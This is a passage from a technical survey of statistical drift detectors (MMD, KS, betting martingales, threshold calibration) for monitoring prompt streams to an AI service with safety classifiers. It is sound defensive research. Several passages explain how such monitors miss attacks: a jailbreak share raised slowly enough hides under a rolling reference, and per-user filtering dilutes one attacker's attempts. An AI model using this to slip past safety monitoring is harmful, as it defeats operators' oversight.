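The wild bootstrap removes most of the excess alarms on dependent data, but only the plain weights bring the false alarm rate close to 5%. They are too strict when the samples are independent. The unequal-size version, which suits monitoring against a large reference sample, still raises false alarms two to three times as often as intended on dependent data, even with 900 and 600 observations.

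When the sounds differed, the unequal-size version detected it in 60% of runs at the smallest size, 89.8% at the middle size and 99.5% at the largest. Permutation detected it every time, but that result is meaningless because permutation also reported a difference on nearly all unchanged data.

### Adversarially altered images

Gao, Liu and colleagues applied the wild bootstrap to neural networks in an influential 2021 paper, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had reported that the MMD test could not distinguish batches of adversarial images, altered slightly to make a classifier err, from ordinary ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and also found that the test failed with a Gaussian kernel on raw images. They attributed the failure to the kernel's poor fit to images, its untuned bandwidth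 and dependence among the altered images.

For the first two problems, they built a deep kernel of the form used by Liu, Xu and colleagues, but took its features from the penultimate layer of an already trained classifier. They had to tune only two bandwidths and a small constant. In the main comparisons, they tuned the kernel on 500 ordinary and 500 altered images and tested it on other batches of up to 500. Pixel changes were limited to between 6 and 20 brightness levels out of 255.

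The new test had the highest power of all the tests compared, across attacks, attack strengths and batch sizes, and it kept its advantage when only part of the batch was altered. It also worked well when the images had been built to fool a different network from the one that supplied the features. On unaltered images from two other datasets, its false alarm rates were 5.3% and 4.9%. Using the wild bootstrap with a tuned Gaussian kernel on raw images, or with a deep kernel with newly learned features, did not close the gap in power, so the classifier's features account for much of the gain.

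Gao and colleagues also attacked the detector itself. Ordinary adversarial images fooled the classifier every time, compared with 89% of the time for images optimised only to lower the detector's signal-to-noise ratio and 61% for images optimised for both goals. The test still detected the altered batches. However, the detector's own developers ran these attacks, and a better attack might be more effective against it.

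The evidence about dependence is weaker. Gao and colleagues built two sets of altered images that they expected to be dependent. One contained altered versions of the classifier's training images, and the other mixed four altered versions of each test image. At the strongest alteration, a standard dependence score was 13% and 14% higher in these sets than in ordinary images. At the weakest, it was about 1% higher. But the score is above zero even for independent images because the sample is finite, and this excess can grow simply because altered images are less similar to one another, so a rise of this size is not clear evidence of dependence.

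When both samples came from such a set, the permutation test with a tuned Gaussian kernel gave too many false alarms, and the wild bootstrap brought the rate back to about 5%. Gao and colleagues chose l from eight values between 0.1 and 20 by checking the false alarm rate on ordinary images, and settled on 0.2. Ordinary images are independent, so this way of choosing l favours independent weights. At l = 0.2, neighbouring weights have a correlation of only 0.007, so the procedure is nearly the same as using independent weights. The weights therefore can't have corrected the false alarm rate by reproducing the dependence between inputs.

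The wild bootstrap is also less necessary for detecting attacks than it seems. The null hypothesis in Gao and colleagues' problem is that the batch contains ordinary, independent images, and permutation already controls the false alarm rate in that case. Dependence among altered images matters only when the test compares one altered set with another.

### What this means for a stream of prompts

Unlike those images, prompts depend on one another even in ordinary traffic, so a monitor has to account for dependence even when nobody is attacking it. The weight process assumes related inputs are close together, which suits video frames better than a busy chat service. If thousands of people are typing at once, a user's next question may arrive hundreds of positions after the last. Sorting each window by user before assigning weights would put related prompts side by side. Giving all of a user's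 prompts the same weight would be more direct, but the proof by Chwialkowski and colleagues doesn't cover this method.

The operator can also remove most of the dependence before testing by keeping one prompt per user. In the example with 30 near-copies, this leaves 71 roughly independent prompts, whose average varies far less than that of the full 100. This makes a change across the whole user population easier to detect, and ordinary permutation works again. However, the monitor now measures users rather than prompts. If the 30 near-copies are one attacker's attempts at a jailbreak, their share of the window falls from 30% to about 1.4%, and the test will probably miss them.

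## False alarms when the test is run continuously

Calibration by permutation or bootstrap controls the false alarm rate of one test on one window. A monitor tests each new window for months, and every test can raise a false alarm. With α at 0.05 and 50 independent windows, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

To keep the probability of a false alarm across all 50 windows at 5%, the operator has to run each test at a level of 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%. A permutation test needs roughly a thousand reshuffles to produce a p-value that small, so Yang's monitoring service, which uses 200 by default, could never raise an alarm at that level. With 999 reshuffles, a single reshuffled value above the observed one is enough to prevent an alarm, so the test is still erratic: a window whose true p-value is 0.05% would set off the alarm in only about 61% of runs.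 With 9,999 reshuffles, it would do so in 97% of runs.

The stricter level also reduces power. If the statistic is roughly normal, a change that a 5% test detects in 80% of windows is detected in only 27% of windows at 0.1%. This loss matters less if the change persists, because the monitor tests again with each window and needs 3.7 windows on average to detect the change, instead of 1.25.

The 50 windows share a reference sample, so their results are not quite independent, and false alarms cluster in some deployments and are rare in others. The average is still 2.5 false alarms per 50 windows at α = 0.05.

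### Overlapping windows

When a test runs on a sliding window, the number of tests is a poor guide to the false alarm rate because successive windows share most of their data. Suppose the statistic is the average of one normally distributed feature over the last 100 prompts, and a single test exceeds the threshold 5% of the time when the distribution has not changed. Testing the first full window and then retesting after each of the next 100 prompts gives 101 tests. The probability of at least one false alarm would be 99.4% if these tests were independent, and 9.75% if only the two windows with no shared prompts counted. The correct value is about 24%. Dividing α by 101 is therefore far too strict, and correcting for only two tests is far too lax.

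The overlap also makes false alarms more likely early in a run. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, by Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, explains that a window that has just passed the test shares all but one of its prompts with the next window, which is then likely to pass too. A detector with a constant threshold is therefore more likely to raise a false alarm when its first window fills, and while the second window's worth of prompts arrives, than it is later. This makes an alarm on the first day weaker evidence of a change than the same alarm a month later.

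### A threshold from the maximum over simulated streams

One solution is to calibrate the threshold for the whole monitoring run instead of a single test. The operator runs the monitor on many streams of ordinary traffic, records the statistic's largest value in each stream, and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima. The test windows overlap in the simulated streams just as they do in the live one, so no separate correction is needed.

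Leong calibrated a monitor on classifier scores this way. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the recent scores and of a frozen reference. Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, most of them 500 prompts long, and set each classifier's threshold at the 97th percentile of the 50 streams' maximum KS values. The table gives the share of control streams, each with 500 harmless prompts, that triggered an alarm.

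| Classifier | False alarm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 6.2% to 14.4% |

The spread could be mostly noise in the thresholds, a possibility that Leong raises but did not test. The 97th percentile of 50 values depends on only the two or three largest. By calculation, a threshold set at the second-largest of 50 independent maxima gives a true false alarm rate that averages 3.9%, but one time in ten the rate is below 0.7% or above 9.1%. Leong's streams were not independent. They came from a pool of 1,000 prompts, enough for only two streams of 500 with no prompts in common, and one stream held the same 500 prompts as every control stream. Leong therefore warns that the measured rates are not an independent estimate. In the streams that contained a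 change, 68 of 800 monitors (8.5%) raised an alarm before it arrived, compared with 5.6% of the control streams.

These rates apply to 500 prompts. A service that handles 100,000 prompts a day processes 200 such stretches, so a rate of 2% would mean about four false alarms daily. The simulated streams must be as long as the period the operator wants the guarantee to cover, which takes a lot of ordinary traffic. The procedure works for MMD as well as for KS because it needs only the maximum of a statistic.

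### Mixed traffic

The simulated streams must also resemble live traffic in content. Leong built a more varied collection of harmless prompts from a safety dataset, general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. On this collection, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% with the DeBERTa classifier, the only one Leong tested this way. When Leong recalibrated the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

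Creative writing contributed most to the increase. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe. Leong removed every prompt with a score above 0.5, but the remaining creative prompts still had a noticeably different score distribution. Live traffic would include the removed prompts, so the increase could be larger in practice. Only 74 of the 3,768 remaining prompts were code, so the experiment provides little evidence about a service that programmers use heavily.

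The experiment also tested a cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), which adds up small deviations over time instead of comparing windows. In one run its false alarm rate rose to 100% on mixed traffic, and in another it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not reconcile the two runs and makes no claim for the detector.

### Fixing the expected time between false alarms

For a monitor with no planned end date, the expected run time is a more natural target than the chance of any false alarm. It is the average number of prompts before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise aim for a chosen expected run time and a constant chance of a false alarm at every step. If the expected run time is 5,000 prompts, each new prompt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so half of such monitors would raise one within about 3,500 prompts.

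They find the thresholds by simulation from a reference of m prompts, with a window of w and α equal to one divided by the run time:

1. Draw m − 2w + 1 prompts at random, without replacement, to act as the reference. The 2w − 1 prompts left over form a short stream with no change.
2. Slide the window along this stream and compute the statistic at each of its w positions.
3. Repeat B times.
4. For the first position, choose the threshold that a fraction α of the simulations exceed, and discard those simulations.
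5. For each later position, do the same with the simulations that remain.

Discarding simulations that have already fired reproduces live monitoring, where the monitor reaches its second test only if the first did not fire. The threshold changes for the first w tests and then stays constant, because by then every prompt in the window except the newest has been part of as many passed tests as its position allows. The simulated stream and the simulated reference should share no prompts, because shared prompts would make the two sets look too similar and the threshold too low.

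Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise compared this method with two earlier detectors on synthetic data, using 1,000 reference points, windows of 25 and target run times from 128 to 1,024. The earlier detectors missed their targets by 15% to 25% on average, and the new method by about 1%. On one dataset, the earlier MMD detector's run time was about 30% too long when the target was 128 and about 30% too short when it was 1,024. The better calibration did not make detection slower. In a larger test on tissue scans from several hospitals, with 20,000 reference scans, windows of 100 and a target of 5,000, the average run time was 4,949. After a switch to scans from a new hospital, the alarm came after 53 scans on average.

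These averages cover many reference sets (150 configurations for the scans), so they don't show how far one deployed monitor's run time can differ from its target. The method also assumes that successive inputs are independent, so its thresholds, like those from reshuffling, are too low if live prompts arrive in related groups.

Busy services also need very long run times. At 100,000 prompts a day, one false alarm a month corresponds to a run time of 3 million if the monitor tests after every prompt, and estimating a threshold that only one simulation in 3 million exceeds would require millions of simulations. Testing a separate window of 100 once every 1,000 prompts leaves 3,000 tests a month, so α can be 1/3,000 and 2,999 resamples are enough. The drawback is a delay of up to 1,000 prompts before the next test, about 14 minutes at that volume.

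### Betting against the null hypothesis

Betting tests remove the need to decide in advance how long the monitor will run. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, describe a version for two samples. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, one prompt at a time, that live prompts differ from reference prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. Using only past data, choose a function g with values between −½ and ½, and a stake λ between −1 and 1.
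2. Take the next live prompt y and a fresh reference prompt x.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(g(x) − g(y)).
4. Raise the alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

If λ is 0.5, g(x) is 0.3 and g(y) is −0.1, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2. If the two prompts had come in the opposite order, it would have been multiplied by 0.8. When nothing has changed, both orders are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 whatever g and λ are. The wealth is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its current value.

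By Ville's inequality, if a nonnegative martingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected wealth is then at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, and a fair game can't raise it above 1 under any stopping rule, so that probability is at most 1/20. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, a 2023 paper that builds a similar test from a model's predictions, describes the inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every prompt without correcting for repeated testing.

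For MMD, g is an estimate of the witness function from the earlier pairs. After a change, g(x) tends to be larger than g(y), and the wealth grows exponentially. For example, if g(x) − g(y) averages 0.05 and its square averages 0.1, the best stake is 0.5. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.0125 per pair, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 240 pairs, plus the time to learn g and λ. Halving the average difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The method needs no permutations.

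The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- Each new input comes with a fresh reference point.
- The pairs are independent of one another, and swapping the two members of a pair makes no difference to its distribution when nothing has changed.
- The gambler fixes g and λ before seeing the pair.
- The payoff is bounded, so that the wealth can't become negative.

The swapping condition is weaker than requiring a constant distribution. Traffic may vary between day and night as long as each night-time prompt is paired with a night-time reference prompt.

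The need for fresh reference points is the hardest condition to satisfy. At 100,000 prompts a day, a service uses up a store of 10,000 reference prompts in less than two and a half hours. Reusing the store, or replacing it with an estimated average, gives the gambler an edge even when traffic hasn't changed, because the reference sample always differs a little from the distribution that produced it.

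Leong's own betting test, which compares each score with a reference mean estimated from 500 scores, raises more false alarms than it would with the true mean. In simulated streams of 500 steps with a target of 5%, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true mean, between 1.0% and 4.5% with an estimate from 500 scores, and between 0.2% and 2.2% with an estimate from 2,000. All of these rates are below 5%, but the streams were short. If the estimate is off by one standard error, a test with the best stake reaches a wealth of 20, the alarm threshold for a 5% target, after about six times as many prompts as there are reference scores. That is about 3,000 prompts for a reference of 500 and 60,000 for a reference of 10,000.

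### Restarting the bets

A single bet started at deployment works well if the stream differs from the reference from the start. If the change comes after months of normal traffic, the gambler may have lost much of the wealth by then. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo address this in *E-detectors* (2022) by starting a new bet at every time step and combining the bets, either by adding up their wealth or by taking the largest.

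Adding up the wealths guarantees a minimum expected run time. When nothing has changed, each bet has an expected wealth of at most 1, so after n steps the expected total is at most n. Likewise, the expected total at the moment of the alarm is at most the expected number of steps. If the alarm requires a total of 5,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 5,000 steps. The real average may be much longer, which would make detection slower than necessary. The simulation method of Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise aims for the exact expected run time instead of a lower bound.

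An operator could instead bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm by dividing a total starting wealth of 1 among all possible start times. Bets that start late then have very little wealth, so the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

Reducing false alarms need not slow detection much. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the best possible delay for a detector with an expected run time of at least 1/α is proportional to log(1/α), even if both distributions are known. Going from one false alarm in 5,000 steps to one in 5 million therefore multiplies the best possible delay by only 1.8. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the theory to the case where the same distributions are possible before and after the change, and gives detectors for both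 kinds of guarantee.

### The scan martingale

Leong tried a similar idea, a scan martingale, to avoid setting a separate threshold for each classifier. The detector turns each new score into a p-value by taking the fraction of the 500 reference scores at or above it and the fraction at or below it, counting the new score in both, and doubling the smaller fraction. A new bet starts at every step, and 50 bets run at a time. The detector multiplies each running bet's wealth by 0.3 · p^(−0.7), which averages 1 if p is uniformly distributed, so the wealth grows when p is below about 0.18 and shrinks otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when any bet's wealth reaches 50/0.05, or 1,000.

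The smallest possible p-value is 2/501, which multiplies the wealth by 14.3. Three such p-values in a row are enough to trigger an alarm, so one user who sends three consecutive extreme prompts could trigger it.

With the same settings for all four classifiers, the scan martingale had a false alarm rate of 0.0% to 1.0% on 200 unchanged streams per classifier, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. However, it did not detect changes more reliably than the KS monitor, and on the two larger classifiers it was much less reliable when only part of the traffic had changed.

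Leong says that the low false alarm rate is a measured result and that no bound on it has been proven. Ville's inequality requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, and Leong does not prove this for a detector that keeps reusing a frozen reference. If the 500 reference scores happen to include too few high ones, every later high score gets a p-value that is too small. The bound on the 50 simultaneous bets also covers only 50 steps, and the test streams ran for many more. If the p-values were valid, the argument for adding up bets would still guarantee an average of at least 1,000 prompts before a false alarm, but this is much weaker than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising one.

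The measurement is also favourable to the detector, because Leong drew the unchanged streams, with replacement, from the same 500 scores that made up the reference. No score could therefore fall outside the reference's range, as scores from held-out prompts sometimes would.

### References that grow old

All these methods assume that ordinary traffic keeps the distribution it had when the operator collected the reference. Over months, topics change, new customers arrive and people learn to write prompts differently. A frozen reference eventually differs from acceptable traffic, and the monitor then fires constantly. These are not technically false alarms, since the distribution has changed, but nobody can act on them.

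For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which the monitor keeps refilling with recent prompts. However, the paper's own monitors use frozen references, and it does not compare the two under gradual harmless drift. A rolling reference can hide a slow change. Suppose the average of one feature moves by 0.01 standard deviations a day, and the reference always consists of prompts from a week ago. The gap between the window and the reference then stays at 0.07 standard deviations. The average of 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the monitor will rarely detect the change. Against a frozen reference, the gap after 50 days is 0.5 standard deviations, or five standard errors. A rolling reference can also hide an attack if the attacker increases the share of jailbreak prompts slowly enough.

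A compromise is to replace the frozen reference only at intervals, after someone has labelled a sample of recent prompts and confirmed that the classifier still handles them well. The operator has to recompute the thresholds at each replacement. Running a rolling reference alongside the frozen one also helps distinguish sudden changes, which both detect, from gradual ones, which only the frozen one detects.

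### Changes the operator expects

Some differences between the window and the reference recur every day. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a wildlife camera whose reference covers day and night. A batch of night-time images should contain no daytime animals, so their absence shouldn't raise an alarm every evening. In the paper's simulations, ordinary two-sample tests were badly miscalibrated even when the window covered only a slightly narrower range of conditions than the reference. Cobb and Van Looveren add that operators often respond to false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, which also hides the changes that matter.

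For a single simple factor such as the hour, the operator can compare each window with the reference prompts from the same hour, which removes the daily cycle. If 10,000 reference prompts are spread evenly over the day, each hour has about 417. With a window of 100, using these 417 instead of all 10,000 increases the variance of the difference between the two averages by only 23%.

When inputs must match on several factors at once, such as hour, language and customer, the matching subsets become too small. Cobb and Van Looveren's method instead records a context for every input and tests whether inputs with similar contexts still have the same distribution. The method holds out some of the window's contexts, for example a quarter, computes an MMD for each one using only pairs of inputs whose contexts are close to it, and averages these values to get the statistic. Ordinary reshuffling would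 mix night-time inputs into daytime groups, so the method fits a model that estimates, from the context alone, the probability that an input belongs to the window. Each resample then assigns inputs to the window with that probability, so most night-time inputs stay in the window.

The context-aware test was well calibrated in the experiments. One experiment used photographs from six broad classes, with the classifier's prediction as the context, and the window contained only images that the classifier had assigned to some of the classes. An ordinary MMD test is not designed to tolerate this difference between the window and the reference, and a method that subsampled the reference to match the window did not stay calibrated. When the content of only one or two classes changed, the context-aware test was also more powerful than ordinary MMD because it concentrated on the relevant comparisons.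 With three or more changed classes, the two were about equally powerful.

The choice of context determines which changes the monitor ignores. A safety team might use the classifier's score as context so that changes in the mix of easy and hard prompts don't trigger alarms. But in the earlier example of a viral jailbreak, the monitor would then treat the rise in unsafe prompts as a permitted change of context and raise no alarm. The method also can't assess a context that the reference lacks. If language is part of the context and the first Portuguese prompts arrive after the reference was collected, there is nothing to compare them with, and the operator needs a separate check for new contexts.

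## Univariate score tests and what theory says about their power

The monitor can also ignore the embeddings and test only the scores. Each prompt then contributes one number, and tests for comparing two sets of numbers date from the 1930s. These tests are fast and need little calibration, but they can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

### Choosing the score

For a safety classifier, the obvious score is the probability of "unsafe". For a classifier with many classes, common choices are the highest class probability, the entropy of the class probabilities, and the energy. The entropy is larger when the classifier spreads its probability more evenly. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw class weights, and it depends on information that the probabilities don't contain. For example, raw weights of 2 and 6 give the same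 two probabilities as raw weights of 12 and 16, but the energies are about −6 and −16.

The highest probability and the entropy are poorly suited to a safety classifier. A prompt with a 0.02 probability of "unsafe" and one with 0.98 have the same highest probability, 0.98, and the same entropy, so neither score would change if all the traffic moved from the first kind to the second.

### The KS statistic

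The KS test compares the cumulative curves of the two sets of scores. A sample's curve gives the fraction of its scores at or below each value x. The statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, and the window scores are 0.03, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. All four reference scores are at or below 0.10, but only one of the four window scores is. The gap at x = 0.10 is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the largest at any x, so D = 0.75.

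D depends only on the order of the eight scores, so replacing each probability by its logarithm, or by any other increasing function, does not change it. If the traffic has not changed, the scores are independent and no two are equal, then each of the 70 ways to assign four of the eight positions to the window is equally likely, whatever the distribution of the scores. Sixteen of the 70 give a gap of at least 0.75, so the p-value is 0.23. At α = 0.05, the test would raise an alarm only if the two sets of scores were completely separated, which gives a p-value of 2/70.

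The KS test therefore has one null distribution for each pair of sample sizes, whereas MMD's also depends on the data. In large samples, with m reference scores and w window scores, the threshold is:

√(ln(2/α)/2) · √(1/m + 1/w)

At α = 0.05 the first factor is 1.358, so the threshold is 0.192 for two samples of 100 and 0.136 for a reference of 10,000 and a window of 100.

The formula is approximate and, according to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026), can be poor in finite samples. When two samples of four scores are completely separated, it gives a p-value of 0.037 instead of the exact 0.029. It is accurate for two samples of 100, but D moves in steps of 0.01, so the test rejects only when D is at least 0.20 and has a false alarm rate of 3.6%.

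The formula also covers only one test, and a monitor that tests overlapping windows needs a higher threshold, as it does with MMD. In one experiment with a reference of 100 scores, Leong calibrated the threshold over a whole stream and obtained 0.292. If the scores are continuous and independent, an operator can find this threshold without ordinary traffic. The KS statistic depends only on the order of the scores, so a sequence of KS values has the same distribution for uniform random numbers as for unchanged scores. The operator can simulate a million streams of random numbers and use the resulting threshold for any such classifier.

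### Tied scores

Safety classifiers often produce tied scores, which breaks the assumption that no two scores are equal. Leong reports heavy ties near 0. The cumulative curves jump at a tied value, and the monitor can compare them only before and after the jump, so it has fewer places to find a large gap. The standard formula then gives conservative (too large) p-values, as *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020) points out for discrete data.

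If 70% of ordinary prompts score exactly 0 and the other scores are all different, a large-sample calculation gives the test a false alarm rate of about 0.9% at a nominal α of 0.05. The test loses power as a result.

A permutation test corrects this. It works as it does for MMD, with D as the statistic, and *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) notes that it applies to data that are not continuous. It takes little compute, because the monitor sorts the pool once and then only counts along the sorted list for each reshuffle. Storing the log-odds of "unsafe" instead of a rounded probability also avoids some ties.

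Ties can also cause errors in the code. Leong's original detector compared the reference curve just after each jump with the window curve just before it. In the example above, it would have reported a gap of 0.70 between two identical samples. Leong corrected the code and repeated all 800 simulated streams. The first alarm moved in 92 of them, 90 of which used Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma.

### Black-box shift detection

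The case for testing outputs is strongest under label shift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays in summer and 5% in January. Since the classifier is the same, the distribution of X-rays must have changed. They call this black-box shift detection because the test needs only the classifier's outputs.

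Suppose a safety classifier flags 90% of unsafe prompts and 5% of safe ones. Under label shift, the prompts within each class look the same as before, so these two rates stay fixed. If π is the share of unsafe prompts, the share of flagged prompts is:

0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.85π

When π rises from 2% to 10%, the flagged share rises from 6.7% to 13.5%. Conversely, an operator who observes a flagged share of 13.5% in a large sample can infer that 10% of prompts are unsafe. This works even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as it flags the two classes at different rates.

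Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that, under label shift, the distribution of the classifier's predictions changes exactly when the class proportions do. Their result assumes that every class in the new data also occurred in the old data, and that the confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class, is invertible.

A poor classifier, however, makes a weak detector. If it flagged 60% of unsafe prompts and 30% of safe ones, each extra percentage point of unsafe traffic would raise the flagged share by 0.30 points instead of 0.85, and the flagged share would also vary more between samples. Detecting the same small change would take about 27 times as many prompts.

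Without label shift, a change in the distribution of outputs still proves that the distribution of inputs has changed, because the outputs are a fixed function of the inputs. The converse fails, because different input distributions can produce the same output distribution. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct shifts that such a reduction hides, but they speculate that these are very rare unless somebody designs them. They don't offer the method as a defence against attackers.

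Lipton and colleagues also suggest checking the label-shift assumption with embeddings as well as outputs. The operator estimates the new class proportions from the outputs, reweights a labelled reference sample to match them, and computes the MMD between the reweighted reference and the window. In the example, each unsafe reference prompt gets a weight of 5 and each safe one a weight of 0.92. If the MMD is no larger than sampling error, a change in class proportions is enough to explain the alarm.

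### Many outputs and the Bonferroni correction

A classifier with ten classes produces ten probabilities for each input. Rabanser and colleagues run a separate KS test on each output and reject the null hypothesis if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where K is the number of tests. This Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below α, however the outputs depend on one another, because each test raises a false alarm with probability at most α/K.

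The threshold rises slowly with the number of tests:

| Number of KS tests | Level of each test | Threshold, 100 against 100 | Threshold, 10,000 against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.192 | 0.136 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.174 |
| 768 | 0.000065 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| 4,096 | 0.000012 | 0.347 | 0.246 |

The last two rows are the embedding sizes of Leong's DeBERTa classifier and Llama Guard 3. Testing 4,096 activations instead of one score less than doubles the gap needed for an alarm.

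Arnal and colleagues like the combination because it needs no permutations, but warn that Bonferroni can be overly conservative. For example, a two-class classifier's "safe" and "unsafe" probabilities sum to one, so their KS statistics are always equal. Testing both at 0.025 is therefore the same as testing one at 0.025, and the false alarm rate is 2.5% instead of 5%. Less conservative corrections exist, but Rabanser and colleagues note that they usually need assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. A permutation test on the smallest p-value avoids such assumptions if each reshuffle moves all of a prompt's outputs together, but it requires resampling.

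When a monitor has access only to the predicted class, Rabanser and colleagues use a chi-squared test to compare the class counts in the window and the reference. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

### Separating the data from the test

Comparisons of "MMD and KS" often change two things at once: the numbers under test and the test itself. Bar-Shalom and colleagues include all four combinations among their baselines:

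| | A KS test on each number, with Bonferroni | One MMD test on all the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier outputs** | KS-Softmax: detects a change in any one class probability | MMD-Softmax: also detects a change in how the probabilities vary together |
| **Embeddings** | KS-Embeddings: detects a change in any one activation | MMD-Embeddings: also detects a change in how the activations vary together |

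If MMD-Embeddings beats KS-Softmax, the cause could be the richer data, the joint test or both. Telling these apart requires the other two combinations, KS-Embeddings and MMD-Softmax. For a two-class safety classifier, KS-Softmax and MMD-Softmax differ little, since both test a single number.

In the bottom row, the joint test can detect changes that no set of separate KS tests can. Suppose two activations each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation changes from 0.8 to −0.8. Each activation's own distribution stays the same, so the KS tests have nothing to detect at any sample size. MMD with a Gaussian kernel compares the pairs and detects the change.

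When the means shift, the better test depends on how the shift is spread across the activations. The table assumes 768 independent activations with variance 1, a reference sample of 10,000 and a window of 100, as in the earlier example of power in high dimensions.

| Change | Power of KS tests with Bonferroni | Power of MMD |
|---|---|---|
| One activation moves by 0.75 standard deviations | Over 0.9 | About 0.4 |
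| Every activation moves by 0.05 standard deviations | About 0.15 | Over 0.99 |

The KS tests reject if any one activation crosses the threshold, so they are well suited to detecting a large change in a single activation. MMD adds up evidence from all the activations, including hundreds of shifts too small to detect individually, but it also adds up their noise.

### Scores against embeddings

With unlimited data, embeddings can never do worse than scores, because the distribution of scores can't change unless the distribution of embeddings does. The embeddings can also change in ways that leave the score distribution the same.

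The embedding test has its clearest advantage over a score test when the topic changes. In the earlier example, coding questions go from 30% to 70% of the traffic. If the classifier gives them the same distribution of low scores as the prompts they replace, a KS test on scores rejects only at its 5% false alarm rate, however many prompts the window holds. The embeddings of code and ordinary conversation probably differ greatly, so MMD could detect the change in a single window. Arnal and colleagues expect embedding tests to have the advantage under covariate shift in general, because each layer of the network can lose information about the input.

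The score test should have more power than MMD when the change is small and lies along the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts. Suppose users start to phrase ordinary requests more aggressively, which shifts every embedding by half a standard deviation in that direction only. Under the same assumptions as before, the true maximum gap between the cumulative distributions of the score is 0.197 and the threshold is 0.136, so a KS test on the score detects the change in at least about 90% of windows. MMD on all 768 dimensions detects it in only 16%, as in the earlier example, though the difference would be narrower on real embeddings.

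### Partial changes

Usually only part of a window comes from the changed distribution. Let p be the reference distribution, r the new kind of traffic and ε the mixing rate, so that the window follows (1 − ε)p + εr. Both a cumulative curve and a kernel mean are averages over the distribution, so the window's version is the same mixture of the versions for p and r. Subtracting the reference gives:

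- for the cumulative curves, F_window − F_p = ε(F_r − F_p), so the KS gap shrinks by a factor of ε;
- for the kernel means, μ_window − μ_p = ε(μ_r − μ_p), so MMD shrinks by ε and the squared MMD by ε².

This can suggest that MMD is much worse at detecting rare changes. At ε = 0.1, the KS gap keeps a tenth of its full size and the squared MMD only a hundredth. But the noise differs as well. With n prompts in each sample, chance produces KS gaps of order 1/√n and squared MMDs of order 1/n. The signal matches the noise when:

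- for KS, ε · D = a/√n, which gives ε = (a/D)/√n;
- for MMD, ε² · M² = b/n, which gives ε = (√b/M)/√n.

D and M are the gap and the MMD when the whole window has changed, and a and b are constants that depend on the thresholds. Both tests therefore need the mixing rate ε to be of order 1/√n, so detecting a rate half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

With a reference of 100 scores and a window of 100, the KS threshold is 0.192. If a complete change would produce a gap of 0.9, the true gap reaches the threshold at a mixing rate of 0.192/0.9, or about 21%. With Leong's whole-stream threshold of 0.292, the rate is about 32%. Increasing the reference to 10,000 lowers the single-test rate to 15%, and also increasing the window to 400 lowers it to 8%.

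Which test can detect the rarer change depends on the constants. The next table uses a reference of 10,000, a window of 100 and α = 0.05. The MMD figures use the thresholds calculated earlier for different spreads of ordinary variation. They also assume that a complete change gives a squared MMD of 0.2, as it would if two prompts of the same kind had an average similarity of 0.6 and two of different kinds 0.5.

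| Test | Threshold | Value for a complete change | Mixing rate at which the true value reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on scores that the change moves a lot | 0.136 | 0.9 | 15% |
| KS on scores that the change moves a little | 0.136 | 0.3 | 45% |
| MMD, variation along one direction | 0.0115 | 0.2 | 24% |
| MMD, variation equally along 10 directions | 0.0034 | 0.2 | 13% |
| MMD, variation equally along 100 directions | 0.0010 | 0.2 | 7% |

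At these rates, each test fires in about half of the windows or somewhat more. The MMD rows improve with the number of directions only because the calculation holds the squared MMD at 0.2, whereas in practice it often shrinks as the dimension grows. The table therefore does not show which test is better in general, and an operator would have to estimate both constants from examples of the changes that matter.

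### Changes in the tail of the scores

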